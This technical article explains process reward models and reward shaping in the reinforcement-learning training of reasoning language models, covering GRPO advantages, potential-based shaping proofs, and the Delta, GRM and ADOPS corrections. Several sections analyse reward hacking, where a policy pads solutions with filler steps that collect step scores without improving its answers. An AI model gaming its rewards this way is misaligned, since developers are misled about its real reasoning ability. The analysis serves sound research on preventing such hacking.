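# Process reward models and dense rewards in training reasoning models

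## Sparse rewards, step rewards and the credit problem

A process reward model (PRM) is a model trained to score the latest step in a partly written solution to a problem. Researchers developed PRMs for language models that reason in writing, mostly in mathematics and programming. These language models gain much of their skill through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem, a program checks only the final answer, and a training procedure makes successful attempts more likely. A PRM adds feedback on the steps before the answer, which can speed up learning and help locate the step that caused a failure. But its scores are only estimates of how good the reasoning is, and a language model in training can learn to raise them without reasoning any better.

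### Learning from a checked answer

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each next token, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, based on the problem and the text so far, and the software draws one according to those probabilities. Researchers call the model in this role the policy, and one complete attempt at the problem a rollout. A step is a larger unit, such as a line or a paragraph, and its boundaries are partly a matter of convention. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) reports that step scorers generally split the text at fixed markers such as "Step 1".

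In the usual set-up, the policy receives an outcome reward at the end of the solution, which is 1 if the final answer passes the check and 0 if it does not. The reward for every earlier step is 0. The return from any point in the solution is the total reward from there to the end, so with an outcome reward it is the same from every line.

The reward changes the model through a policy-gradient update. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of his online book on training language models from feedback, writes its basic form as

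Δθ ∝ Ψ · ∇θ log πθ(a | s)

where θ stands for the model's parameters, s for the text so far and a for the token that came next. The gradient term is the direction in which to shift the parameters so that this token becomes more probable after this text. Ψ is a number that measures how well things turned out. A positive Ψ raises the token's probability, a negative one lowers it, and a larger one moves it further. The probability of a whole solution is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum, and the update for a solution amounts to one such push per token. With only an outcome reward, every push carries the same Ψ.

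The raw return is a poor choice for Ψ. If the policy already solves a problem nine times in ten, one more success provides little new information. Training methods therefore subtract a baseline, an estimate of the policy's average return, and use the remainder. This remainder, called the advantage, is how much better an attempt or a step did than the policy's average from the same point. As Bay and Yearick (2026) point out in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, subtracting a baseline makes the updates less noisy without changing their average direction.

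Some methods train a second large network to predict the baseline. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), now a standard method for training on checkable answers, does without one. It samples several attempts at the same problem, often eight or sixteen, and compares each with the group:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If two attempts out of eight are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right attempt then gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58, and every token in an attempt gets that attempt's advantage. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) gives a shortcut for right attempts, the square root of the number wrong over the number right, which is √(6/2) in this group. Right attempts get a larger advantage when they are rarer, so a lone success among eight gets √7, or 2.65.

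### When every attempt fails

If a policy solves a problem 1% of the time, eight sampled attempts will all fail with probability 0.99⁸, or about 92%. Every reward is then 0, so the mean and standard deviation are also 0 and the advantage formula divides zero by zero. Standard implementations set the advantage to 0 in this case, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) explains, so the rewards do not change the policy. Many versions of GRPO include a penalty for drifting from a reference model. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) notes that this penalty still acts on such a group, but it carries no information about how to solve the problem. The group would need 69 attempts for an even chance of at least one success.

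The same thing happens when every attempt succeeds. If a model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that a group of G attempts is unanimous, or "silent", is pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ. Bay and Yearick applied this formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with recorded success rates for Llama-3.1-8B. They found that 44% of groups would be silent at a group size of eight, and 17% at a group size of 64. About 11% of the problems would be silent at any size because the model had solved them either always or never in its 64 recorded attempts.

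Those figures are calculated from one fixed model's record, but measurements in training runs look similar. In *ThinkPrior*, Sha, Zhai and Zhao (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 250 competition problems. When problems were drawn at random, 38% of the groups in the first ten updates were silent. Harder problems produce more silent groups. In *InT*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026) found that more than 80% of groups contained no success when training began on a set of problems at mathematical Olympiad level.

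Some fixes require fewer resources than a step scorer. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards groups whose solutions all receive the same reward and samples replacements, which requires extra generation and doesn't help with problems the policy never solves. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) attributes the problem to the group average and proposes fixed scores instead, +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, regardless of the other results in the group. A group of eight failures then produces an update, and the paper proves that on average this update raises the chance of at least one success in a group. However, the update still penalizes all eight solutions in full, including their correct steps.

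### When one step goes wrong

Suppose one of the six failed attempts in the earlier group with two right answers has ten steps. Steps 1 to 7 are sound. Step 8 drops a minus sign, and steps 9 and 10 carry the mistake through to a wrong answer. The attempt's advantage is −0.58 and GRPO applies it to every token, so the update discourages the seven sound steps as strongly as the faulty one. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which steps were responsible for the result.

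A better division is easy to describe. Imagine stopping the attempt after each step and sampling hundreds of continuations, to see how often the policy still reaches the right answer. Say it does so 25% of the time from the start, 40% after step 7, 5% after step 8 and never after step 10. The advantage of a stretch of reasoning is then the change it makes in the chance of success. (The numbers below leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so the whole attempt has an advantage of 0 − 0.25.)

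| Steps | Chance of success, before and after | Advantage by change in chance | Advantage from the outcome reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7, sound | 25% → 40% | +0.15 in all | −0.25 each |
| 8, faulty | 40% → 5% | −0.35 | −0.25 |
| 9–10, built on the fault | 5% → 0% | −0.05 in all | −0.25 each |

The changes in chance add up to −0.25, which is the attempt's whole advantage. The outcome reward hands that full amount to every step.

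This is a smaller problem than it looks, because the outcome reward is right on average. Sound steps also appear in successful attempts. If four of the eight attempts had opened with the same seven steps, and two of those four had succeeded, the opening would have received 2 × 1.73 − 2 × 0.58, or about +2.3, and the update would have favoured it. The errors average out with enough samples, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists relying on many samples as one of four common responses to the problem, alongside PRMs. The number needed can be large, because long solutions seldom share an opening word for word. Yang and colleagues argue that over hundreds of steps the noise can overwhelm the signal.

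Failed attempts contain a good deal of correct work. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Save the Good Prefix*, examined 3,000 wrong solutions from training and found that 88% had at least one correct step before the first error. On average, the correct steps before the first error made up 34% of the steps. Yang and colleagues placed more than 60% of first errors after the fiftieth step, though they relied on a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to find the errors.

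The value of those sound openings is less clear, because a correct step doesn't necessarily bring the solution nearer. In a small test on 30 competition problems, Liu and colleagues found eight that their model failed in all 32 attempts but solved when it continued from the sound opening of one of those failures. However, each opening got 32 new tries, so a single problem could receive up to about a thousand further attempts, and some of the eight may have been solved by luck. Yang and colleagues made a closer comparison on 334 very hard problems, with 32 attempts at each. Their model solved 31 when it continued from a sound opening and 40 when it started from scratch.

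### Rewarding the steps

Sampling a hundred continuations after each of ten steps means a thousand extra runs for one solution. A PRM replaces these runs with a prediction. Its designers first train it on solutions whose steps have been labelled, either by people or by sampling continuations. Then, during the policy's training, the PRM scores each step as the policy generates it, and the score becomes a process reward for that step. *Training Large Language Models for Reasoning through Reverse Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (Xi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this with an outcome reward, which is zero everywhere except at the last token, whereas a process reward can be non-zero at the end of any step.

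Like a PRM, an outcome reward model (ORM) is a trained model, but it reads a whole solution and predicts whether the answer is right. It gives only one score per solution, so it does not help with credit assignment. An answer check differs from both because it involves no learned judgement of the reasoning. It compares the final answer with a known one, or runs a program against tests.

Some alternatives to PRMs need only a check of the final answer. Xi and colleagues start the policy near the end of a known correct solution and move the starting point back as it improves, so that success or failure always reflects a short stretch of new reasoning. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026), from Meta, goes back to an intermediate point in an attempt and samples several new continuations from there. PRMs need to be compared with methods like these as well as with plain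 GRPO.

Training with a PRM usually keeps the answer check and adds the step scores to it. The general form of the objective is

J(θ) = E[ R + λ · (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_K) − β · KL(πθ, π₀) ]

R is the outcome reward, r₁ to r_K are the scores of the K steps, and λ sets the weight of the step scores. The last term is the penalty for drift. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model π₀, and β scales the penalty. E is the average over problems and attempts.

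How the step scores are used matters more than the formula suggests. One published recipe, which Liu and colleagues use for comparison, averages an attempt's step scores, mixes the average with the outcome reward, and assigns the result to the whole attempt. Every token then has the same advantage again, so the seven sound steps in the example still get the same credit or blame as the eighth. Methods that place a reward at the end of each step can treat parts of an attempt differently.

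Averaged step scores provide a training signal even when every attempt in a group fails, since two failures rarely get the same score. But when all the outcome rewards are equal, the learned scorer alone determines the update, and lowering its weight λ does not reduce its influence. GRPO divides each reward's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation, and both are proportional to λ, so it cancels. If one failed attempt has an average step score of 0.70 and the other seven have 0.60, it receives an advantage of 2.65, exactly what a lone correct answer would have received.

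### The bargain

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward in ways that do not serve its purpose. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known case in which a program playing a boat-racing game earned reward for collecting items as well as for winning. The program circled a small area, collecting the same items repeatedly, and never finished the race. Reward hacking is possible because of a proxy gap, the difference between what a reward measures and what its designers want.

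An answer check has a proxy gap too, because a solution can reach the right answer through bad reasoning, which the update then reinforces. This is one argument for PRMs, but the gap is fairly narrow and the policy has few ways to exploit it. Developers adopted answer checking partly to avoid learned reward models, which a policy can exploit in many more ways, and using a PRM brings one back. *My FAULT* (2026), a paper on training agents, accepts that step rewards improve on outcome rewards in mathematics but warns that learned step rewards invite hacking, and it keeps the final result as the trusted signal.

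Yang and colleagues point out in their survey that sparse rewards are harder to hack because they offer fewer degrees of freedom, while each added reward gives the policy something new to exploit. With a PRM, the risk of hacking also grows during training. Pan and colleagues observe that the policy moves steadily towards kinds of text absent from the scorer's training data, so the scorer has to extrapolate. The drift penalty slows this movement, but a large β also slows learning. Some added rewards provably leave the best policy unchanged, but a raw sum of step scores does not guarantee this in general.

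## Proofs about which added rewards leave the goal unchanged

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The program rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point, earning reward on part of each circle and losing none on the rest.

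Reward shaping means adding rewards to the true one to speed up learning, as when PRM scores are added to an answer check. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides, reduces the bicycle problem to a row of four positions with the goal at the far end. Each move has a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. If every move towards the goal earns an extra 3, a move forward and a move back give a net reward of 1, and the rider can repeat this loop forever. Subtracting 3 for every move back fixes the problem, because the loop's net reward is then −2, as it was before shaping.

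### The theorem on potentials

Ng, Harada and Russell turned this remedy into a general rule in 1999. Give every situation s a number Φ(s), its potential, and make the extra reward for each move the change in potential:

F = γΦ(next) − Φ(current)

A discount factor γ below 1 shrinks later rewards. Yang and colleagues note in their survey that language-model training usually sets γ to 1 because every solution has a finite length. For a language model, the situation is the problem plus the text so far, and writing a step appends it to that text. The theorem is that a policy is best with these added rewards if and only if it is best without them, provided the potential is 0 at the end.

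The proof is short when γ = 1. Let s₀ be the bare problem, s₁ the text after one step, and s_K the finished solution. The extras over the whole attempt add up to

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s_K) − Φ(s_{K−1})] = Φ(s_K) − Φ(s₀) = −Φ(s₀)

Each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. This leaves only the potential of the problem before the policy has written anything, which the policy can't affect. The added rewards therefore shift the total for every attempt at a problem by the same amount, so the order of the attempts stays the same.

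| Attempt | Potentials | Extras | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three steps | 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 0 | +0.1, +0.2, −0.8 | −0.5 |
| A wrong turn and a recovery | 0.5, 0.2, 0.9, 0.3, 0 | −0.3, +0.7, −0.6, −0.3 | −0.5 |
| As the first, with 100 filler steps before the last | 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 (held for 100 more steps), 0 | +0.1, +0.2, 0 (100 times), −0.8 | −0.5 |

Adding a plain sum of PRM scores to the reward can change the goal. If the PRM gives each filler step 0.8, a hundred of them add 80 to the total, while a right answer adds 1.

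Klassen's slides give the proof for problems in which chance also affects what happens next. Let Q(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in situation s and acting as well as possible afterwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation, in which R is the reward for the move and s′ is the situation that follows:

Q(s, a) = E[ R + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ]

Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the brackets:

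Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[ R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ · max (Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′)) ]

This is the Bellman equation for the problem with the added rewards, and Q − Φ solves it. Since Φ(s) is the same for every action in s, the action with the highest value stays the same. Klassen adds that the same shift applies to any policy, so nearly optimal policies stay nearly optimal. This matters for language models because training seldom reaches the best possible policy.

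### The final deduction

The condition that the potential ends at 0 is easy to overlook. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024) recount in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* that the original theorem covered tasks that never end or that end in one fixed state. If a task can end in many different states, the potential of the final state remains in the sum, and the policy can influence it. A paper from 2017 fixed this by setting the last potential to 0.

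For written solutions, the guarantee depends entirely on this condition. The text so far contains every earlier step, so any score that depends only on that text is a change in some potential Φ, namely the running total of the scores. A hundred filler steps scored at 0.8 each raise this total by 80, and each 0.8 is a valid potential difference. A plain sum of scores is unsafe only because the total isn't subtracted at the end.

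Some papers use the potential form without claiming that it leaves the best policy unchanged. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) rewards individual steps of a formal proof and shows that, along any given attempt, these rewards are changes in a potential. It uses this result to explain the design and explicitly claims no guarantee about the best policy. *TACO* (2026), a method for training models that call tools, rewards each tool call by comparing whether a trial answer is correct before and after the call. It too presents the theorem as an argument for the form of the reward, partly because GRPO's normalization comes afterwards.

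Normalization can undo the cancellation. Suppose a training program subtracts the group's average step reward from every step's reward before adding them up. With potentials that start at 0.5 and end at 0, the average added reward is negative, so the subtraction adds a small positive amount to every step. An attempt of average length then totals 0 instead of −0.5, and one twice as long totals +0.5. The program again rewards length, though only relative to the other attempts. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) lists reward normalization among the features of current training systems that require re-examining the old guarantees.

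Bahrpeyma also points out that the classical theorem assumes a fixed potential, but learned scorers often change over time. This is less of a problem for written solutions, because the sum still cancels if a single version of the PRM scores the whole attempt, even if developers retrain it before the next attempt.

### What the guarantee costs

The theorem makes a PRM safe, but it also removes most of its influence. Suppose Ψ, the multiplier in the policy-gradient update, is the full return from a step onwards. If the text before the step is s, the extras from there on cancel down to −Φ(s), so with an outcome reward R

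Ψ = R − Φ(s)

The potential has become a baseline, since it depends only on the text before the step. Its contribution to the average update is zero. For a fixed s, averaging over the possible next steps gives

Σ π(a | s) · ∇log π(a | s) · Φ(s) = Φ(s) · Σ ∇π(a | s) = Φ(s) · ∇1 = 0

The probabilities always add up to 1, so raising some of them lowers others by the same total amount, and the gradients cancel. On average, the policy therefore moves in the same direction as it would with the answer check alone.

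These added rewards therefore don't help the policy learn from problems it never solves. On those problems R is always 0, the average update is 0, and the −Φ(s) terms at individual steps add only noise. With GRPO, which gives each attempt one total reward, even the noise disappears. Every attempt in the group has the same −Φ(s₀) added to its total, and subtracting the group's mean removes it, so a group of eight failures produces no update.

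Potential-based rewards can lower the variance of the updates. Suppose half of the partial solutions in training have a 95% chance of success and half have a 5% chance. With a constant baseline of 0.5, the average of Ψ² is 0.25. With potentials equal to the true chances, it is 0.0475, about a fifth as much, so the policy needs fewer attempts to find the right direction. The theorem guarantees that a bad scorer leaves the average update unchanged, but it does not limit the noise. A scorer that swapped the two chances would raise the average of Ψ² to 0.86.

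The other way to gain is to truncate the return, which produces the precise division of credit that makes PRMs attractive. If Ψ for a step counts only that step's own reward, it becomes Φ(next) − Φ(current), plus the outcome reward if the step is the last. In the earlier ten-step example, potentials equal to the true chances would then credit each step with its own change in the chance of success, so most of the blame would fall on the faulty step 8. With full returns, step 8 gets 0 − 0.40 = −0.40, and the sound step before it gets nearly as much blame, because the chance of success was already high when the policy generated it.

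But truncated returns are right on average only if the potential is the policy's true chance of success. Suppose one possible next step leads to text that the PRM scores at 0.9 although the true chance is 0.1, and another leads to text where the score and the true chance are both 0.5. The truncated return favours the first. The policy loses the 0.9 at the end of the solution, but that loss counts against the final step instead of the step that earned the inflated score. The PRM's errors therefore affect the direction of learning, which the theorem was supposed to prevent.

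Yang and colleagues report in their survey that nearly all methods for language models rely on full returns. With full returns, a potential-based PRM can make training less noisy but cannot change its average direction.

### Shaping as a first guess

An older result leads to a similar view of what potentials do. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares two programs that use Q-learning. Each keeps a table of estimates of Q(s, a), and after each move it shifts the entry for that move towards the reward received plus the best estimate for the next situation. One program starts with an ordinary table and receives potential-based extra rewards. The other receives no extra rewards, but its table starts with Φ(s) added to every entry for situation s.

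Given the same experiences, both learners make identical corrections to their tables. The shaped learner's reward includes Φ(next) − Φ(current). The other learner has Φ(next) in its estimate for the next situation and Φ(current) in the entry it is correcting, so the difference between target and entry is the same for both. The tables always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a situation. Any rule that chooses actions by comparing their estimates therefore behaves identically for both learners, and Wiewiora notes that nearly all the rules in use are of this kind.

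The potential works as a first guess about how good each situation is. Wiewiora warns that a poor guess can greatly slow learning, even though the best policy stays the same. When the task is to reach a goal, estimates that start too low can make the time to find it grow exponentially with the size of the problem. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used the true optimal values as potentials in a 25-by-25 grid world and found that the speed of learning still depended on the learner's initial value estimates.

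*Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls the conditions for the equivalence unrealistically strict, since both learners must see the same sequence of samples. It also cites work in which some forms of shaping provably speed up learners that build a model of their environment. But the equivalence helps explain why shaping has worked better in grid worlds than the baseline argument would suggest. Ng, Harada and Russell found that a good potential helped a program learn a route through a series of goals faster. Q-learning uses the shortest possible truncated return, one reward plus an estimate, so a good initial estimate can spread through its table before the program has ever reached the goal. A language model trained on full returns has no such table, so there is little reason to expect shaping to speed up its learning in the same way.

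### The Delta rule

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, wanted to stop a policy from collecting PRM scores with filler steps, which they had seen happen in training. Their Delta rule also uses differences between scores, but in the opposite order. Write p_k for the PRM's score after step k, K for the number of steps and λ for the weight of the step scores. The extra rewards are

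- λ(p_k − p_{k+1}) for each step before the second-to-last,
- λp_{K−1} for the second-to-last step,
- 0 for the last step, which gets only the outcome reward.

Summing these rewards from step k cancels the later scores, so the return is λp_k + R for every step except the last, where it is R.

With Delta, the added rewards for a whole attempt sum to λp₁, the weighted score of its first step. This total is bounded because a PRM score is at most 1, and a hundred filler steps later in the attempt add nothing to it. For training a policy, this is a large improvement on the plain sum, and Gao and colleagues report that Delta stabilized their training runs.

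Delta resembles potential-based shaping, but it can change which step the policy should prefer. Under potential-based shaping, the return from a step is R minus the potential of the text before it. Under Delta, the return is R plus the score of the text after the step, which depends on what the policy writes. Gao and colleagues gave step scores a weight of 1 and right answers a weight of 5. Suppose the policy can write either a filler step that scores 0.95 and leaves a 60% chance of success, or a useful step that scores 0.70 and leaves a 63% chance. The expected return is 0.95 + 3.00 = 3.95 for the filler and 0.70 + 3.15 = 3.85 for the useful step, so Delta rewards the filler more even though it makes a right answer less likely. With these weights, an extra 0.25 in score outweighs any drop of less than five percentage points in the chance of success.

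The total reward for a whole attempt doesn't show this, since it contains only the first step's score. The difference comes from how training assigns credit. The reward for step 4 contains −λp₅, which depends on step 5, but the return from step 5 leaves out all earlier rewards. If step 5's return also included that term, p₅ would cancel. Delta's step scores therefore affect the middle of a solution only because training subtracts each one from the previous step's reward and not from its own step's return.

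### GRM and ADOPS

PIES, a method Forbes and colleagues describe in a 2024 paper, restores the original goal by lowering the weight of the added reward to zero over the course of training, so that the final stage uses only the true reward. This works poorly with GRPO, whose normalization cancels the weight whenever all the outcome rewards in a group are equal. In those groups, the step scores would keep their full influence until the weight reached exactly zero.

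Two other corrections keep the step scores throughout. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models*, adapted them from their earlier work on general reinforcement learning. Generalized Reward Matching (GRM) subtracts the attempt's average step score from each of its step scores:

F′ₜ = Fₜ − (mean of F over the attempt)

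The corrected scores always add up to 0, so the total reward for an attempt equals its outcome reward. If three steps score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the mean is 0.6 and the corrected scores are +0.3, +0.2 and −0.5. If a hundred steps all score 0.8, each gets a corrected score of 0.

Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Shaping (ADOPS) changes the step rewards only as much as needed to keep correct attempts scoring highest. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) introduced the general method. If an action is worse than the best according to the true reward, ADOPS lowers its added reward until the action is still worse with added rewards included. If an action is among the best, ADOPS raises its added reward until the action matches the other best actions.

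In the version for language models, these cases are attempts with wrong answers and attempts with right ones. Suppose two right attempts at a problem have PRM totals of 3 and 7, and a long wrong attempt has 40. ADOPS raises the 3 to 7, so both right attempts total 8 with the outcome reward of 1. It then cuts the wrong attempt's total to just under 8. It would not change a wrong attempt's PRM total of 2.

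So ADOPS leaves the scorer some influence over the order of wrong attempts, which GRM's totals do not. But its protection is weak. Suppose a GRPO group has two right attempts with totals of 8, five wrong ones cut to just under 8, and one wrong one at 2. The two right attempts and the five wrong ones just below them all get an advantage of about +0.38. This update would reinforce those wrong answers almost as strongly as the right ones, even though the best policy is still the one that answers correctly.

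### The VersaPRM audit

Forbes and colleagues tested the corrections on the VersaPRM dataset, which contains about 84,000 attempts at 5,750 questions from MMLU-Pro, an exam-style benchmark covering many subjects. The dataset labels each reasoning step +1 if it is good and −1 if it is poor, and records whether each attempt's answer was right. They added up the rewards for each attempt and compared the total with the highest total for the same question. They counted an attempt as misranked if it was right but scored below the highest total, or wrong but matched it.

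| Step reward added to the outcome | Right, but below the top | Wrong, but at the top | Misranked in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw labels | 44.8% | 3.2% | 48.0% |
| Delta | 0.6% | 13.5% | 14.1% |
| GRM | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ADOPS | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The 48% figure for raw labels overstates the danger. When each correct line is labeled +1, a correct ten-line solution outscores a correct five-line one, and the shorter solution counts as misranked even though both answers are right. The 3.2% of attempts (roughly 2,700) that were wrong but still ranked first are more worrying.

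Delta's 13.5% also needs some care to interpret. If Forbes and colleagues applied the rule as published with equal weights, a wrong attempt can total at most 1, while a right attempt of several lines totals 2 if its first line is good. Wrong attempts would then rank first mainly on questions with no right attempt, or none that started well. The paper doesn't break the figure down by question.

The zeros for GRM were certain in advance because its corrected step rewards add up to 0, so ranking attempts by their total rewards is the same as ranking them by the answer check. Discarding the labels would have produced the same zeros. The audit used stored attempts and labels and involved no policy training, so it cannot show whether either method improves reasoning or prevents reward hacking during training.

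### Credit from later rewards only

Another difficulty with GRM is that the reward for a step can depend on later actions. The 2024 version ruled this out by requiring added rewards to be "future-agnostic". The 2026 version drops one of the 2024 conditions and subtracts a mean over the whole attempt, which includes later steps. This is harmless if every step gets credit for the attempt's full total, but then the step scores cancel completely and training uses only the answer check.

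Many methods instead credit each step only with the rewards from that step onwards. Suppose the policy has written four steps that scored 0.5 each. If it adds two more steps at 0.5 and reaches the right answer, the mean is 0.5, every corrected score is 0, and the return from step 5 is 1. If it instead writes 96 filler steps at 0.9 and gives a wrong answer, the mean rises to 0.884 and each filler step earns 0.016. The return from step 5 is then 96 × 0.016, or about 1.54, which is higher than the return for the right answer.

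The filler does not raise the total reward for the attempt, because the higher mean lowers the reward of each of the first four steps by 0.384, which cancels the filler's gain of 1.54. But the policy has already written those steps, and credit based on later rewards does not count their loss against the filler. The possible gain also grows with the number of steps already written. After 50 steps that averaged 0.5, filler scored at 0.9 could gain almost 20.

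Forbes and colleagues do not say which way of assigning credit their proof assumes. The proof holds for the total reward of a complete attempt, but the example shows that it does not hold when actions are credited with later rewards. Their 2024 paper describes a similar flaw in an earlier shaping method, whose guarantee held for the first action of an attempt but not for later ones.

Fixing GRM by making each reward independent of later steps would bring back the baseline problem. If the added rewards always sum to the same total, those still to come equal that total minus those already given. That amount then depends only on the earlier text, so it acts as a baseline and doesn't change the average update. With full returns, a step scorer can therefore change what the policy learns on average only if the added rewards depend on later steps, as in Delta and GRM, or if their total differs between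 attempts, as with raw scores and ADOPS.

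## Theory on whether step feedback is needed and what it should measure

Labelling every step of a solution takes far more work than checking its answer, so it is worthwhile only if step labels contain information that a learner couldn't get from a larger number of checked answers. Researchers conventionally thought they did, because learning from outcomes seemed to need data that covered whole attempts, while learning from step rewards needed data that covered only single steps.

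### Learning step rewards from totals

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, compared the two kinds of feedback for a learner with a fixed collection of recorded attempts. In one version, the record includes the reward for each step. In the other, it includes only the total, R. A learner with totals can still estimate step rewards by choosing a function r̂ whose sums match the totals as closely as possible:

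minimize Σ ( r̂(s₁, a₁) + … + r̂(s_H, a_H) − R )²

Here H is the number of steps, and the outer sum runs over the recorded attempts.

r̂ fits the recorded attempts, but a better policy would produce different ones. Suppose a task has 20 moves with two options each, and the moves in the recorded attempts were chosen at random. A policy that always picks the first option makes each of its moves twice as often as they appear in the record, but it produces its full sequence of moves 2²⁰ times as often, or about a million. Older error bounds for learning from totals grew with the full-sequence ratio of about a million, while bounds for learning from step rewards grew with the per-move ratio of 2.

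Jia and colleagues proved that the smaller ratio is enough for totals too. With n recorded attempts, the estimated value of any policy differs from its true value by at most a constant times

H^{3/2} · √( C · log(|𝓡|/δ) / n )

with probability at least 1 − δ. C is the largest ratio for a single step (2 in the example) and |𝓡| is the number of candidate reward functions. The learner can therefore fit r̂ on half of the record, use it to fill in step rewards for the other half, and run any method that expects step rewards. The price is an extra error of the same form, with C now covering every policy the method might return.

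The theorem assumes that the attempts are independent, that the true reward function is among the candidates, and that the total is the sum of the step rewards and lies between 0 and 1. It also assumes that what happens next depends only on the current situation and action.

The proof has to rule out errors in r̂ that cancel in the recorded attempts but not in other attempts. For example, r̂ could be much too high early on and much too low later, and still match every recorded total. But when recorded attempts pass through the same situation halfway, what follows does not depend on how each one got there. If the errors accumulated by then varied widely between attempts, later errors could not cancel them every time, and some totals would be wrong. A close fit therefore requires the accumulated error to be nearly the same for every route into a situation, except in situations that are rare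 in the record. A new policy visits those at most C times as often as they occur in the record, so r̂'s errors add up to nearly zero on almost all of the new policy's attempts.

The fit can be badly wrong about individual steps. But if the accumulated error depends only on the situation, each step's error is a change in a potential, which leaves the goal unchanged. The learner can therefore find a good policy without an accurate value for each step.

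### The price of having only outcomes

The theorem allows the amount of data to grow with H³, which is 125,000 for a 50-step solution, but this is an upper limit. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) establishes how much data is actually needed. When each step's reward ranges from 0 to 1, the best possible method that sees only total rewards needs about H⁴/ε² attempts to reach an error of ε. An earlier result puts the minimum for step rewards at H³/ε², so learning from totals takes H times as much data, or fifty times as much for 50 steps. GRPO does not estimate step rewards from totals, so these results don't limit how much worse it might do than the best method.

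For language models, the comparison has two larger gaps. First, a situation contains all the text so far, so only one route leads to it. The ratio for the last step then equals the ratio for the whole attempt, and in the 20-move example C becomes a million as well. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this when they apply their result to a method for training on preferences, and they suggest robotics as a field where different routes do lead to the same situation.

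The second gap is in the definition of step feedback, which in the theorem means the rewards that add up to the outcome. With an answer check, those rewards are 0 for every step except the last, so a learner that sees them gets no information beyond the result. A person's judgement that step 8 is wrong is a different kind of information, and the theorem does not show that a learner can do without it.

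Ren and Xie also studied a case closer to mathematics, in which an attempt succeeds only if every step does. They proved that a learner with only outcomes may need a number of attempts that grows as 2^H. For example, random settings open a lock with 20 two-way switches about once in a million tries, and all the failures look alike. If a light showed which switches were right, one try would be enough to find the right setting. Written mathematics is easier, since many routes lead to the right answer and a trained policy does far better than random guessing. Still, *The Critical Horizon* (2026) identifies the same basic limit for reasoning: without step labels, any test of whether a step was correct has to rely on how that step shifts the outcomes.

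All of this concerns a fixed record, whereas a language model in reinforcement learning generates its own attempts. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) gives a method for that setting. Its data needs again grow with H³, but it relies on an optimization that the paper describes as computationally inefficient. The paper also gives a two-step problem, with a reward that depends on d unknown numbers, where learning from step rewards takes about d² attempts but learning from outcomes takes a number exponential in d. It also shows that fitting r̂ first and exploring afterwards can fail completely, because the learner may never make the attempts that would reveal the errors in r̂.

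### Advantages and values as rewards

Jia and colleagues' other main result concerns step rewards that developers estimate by sampling continuations. Take any policy μ. Let Q^μ(s, a) be the expected return if μ takes over after action a, and V^μ(s) the expected return if it takes over before. The advantage A^μ is the difference between them. If J(π) is the expected total reward of a policy π, and training replaces the true rewards with A^μ, the new total is

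J(π) − J(μ)

J(μ) doesn't depend on π, so the same policy is best under both rewards, even if μ is a poor policy. For a written solution, this is again potential-based shaping, with μ's chance of success as the potential.

The guarantee weakens quickly when a model has to estimate the advantages. The loss can reach 2H√C times the root-mean-square error of the estimates. With 10 steps (H = 10), C = 4 and an error of 0.05, the bound is 2, which is uninformative because returns only range from 0 to 1.

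Using Q^μ as the step reward can go wrong even when the estimates are perfect. In Jia and colleagues' counterexample, a policy makes two moves. If it first goes left, the second move earns 1 or 0. If it first goes right, the second move earns 2/3 or 1/2. The policy μ goes left and would make the worse second move on either side, so Q^μ is 0 for going left and 1/2 for going right.

| First move, then the better second move | True reward | Sum of Q^μ | Sum of A^μ |
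|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Right | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |

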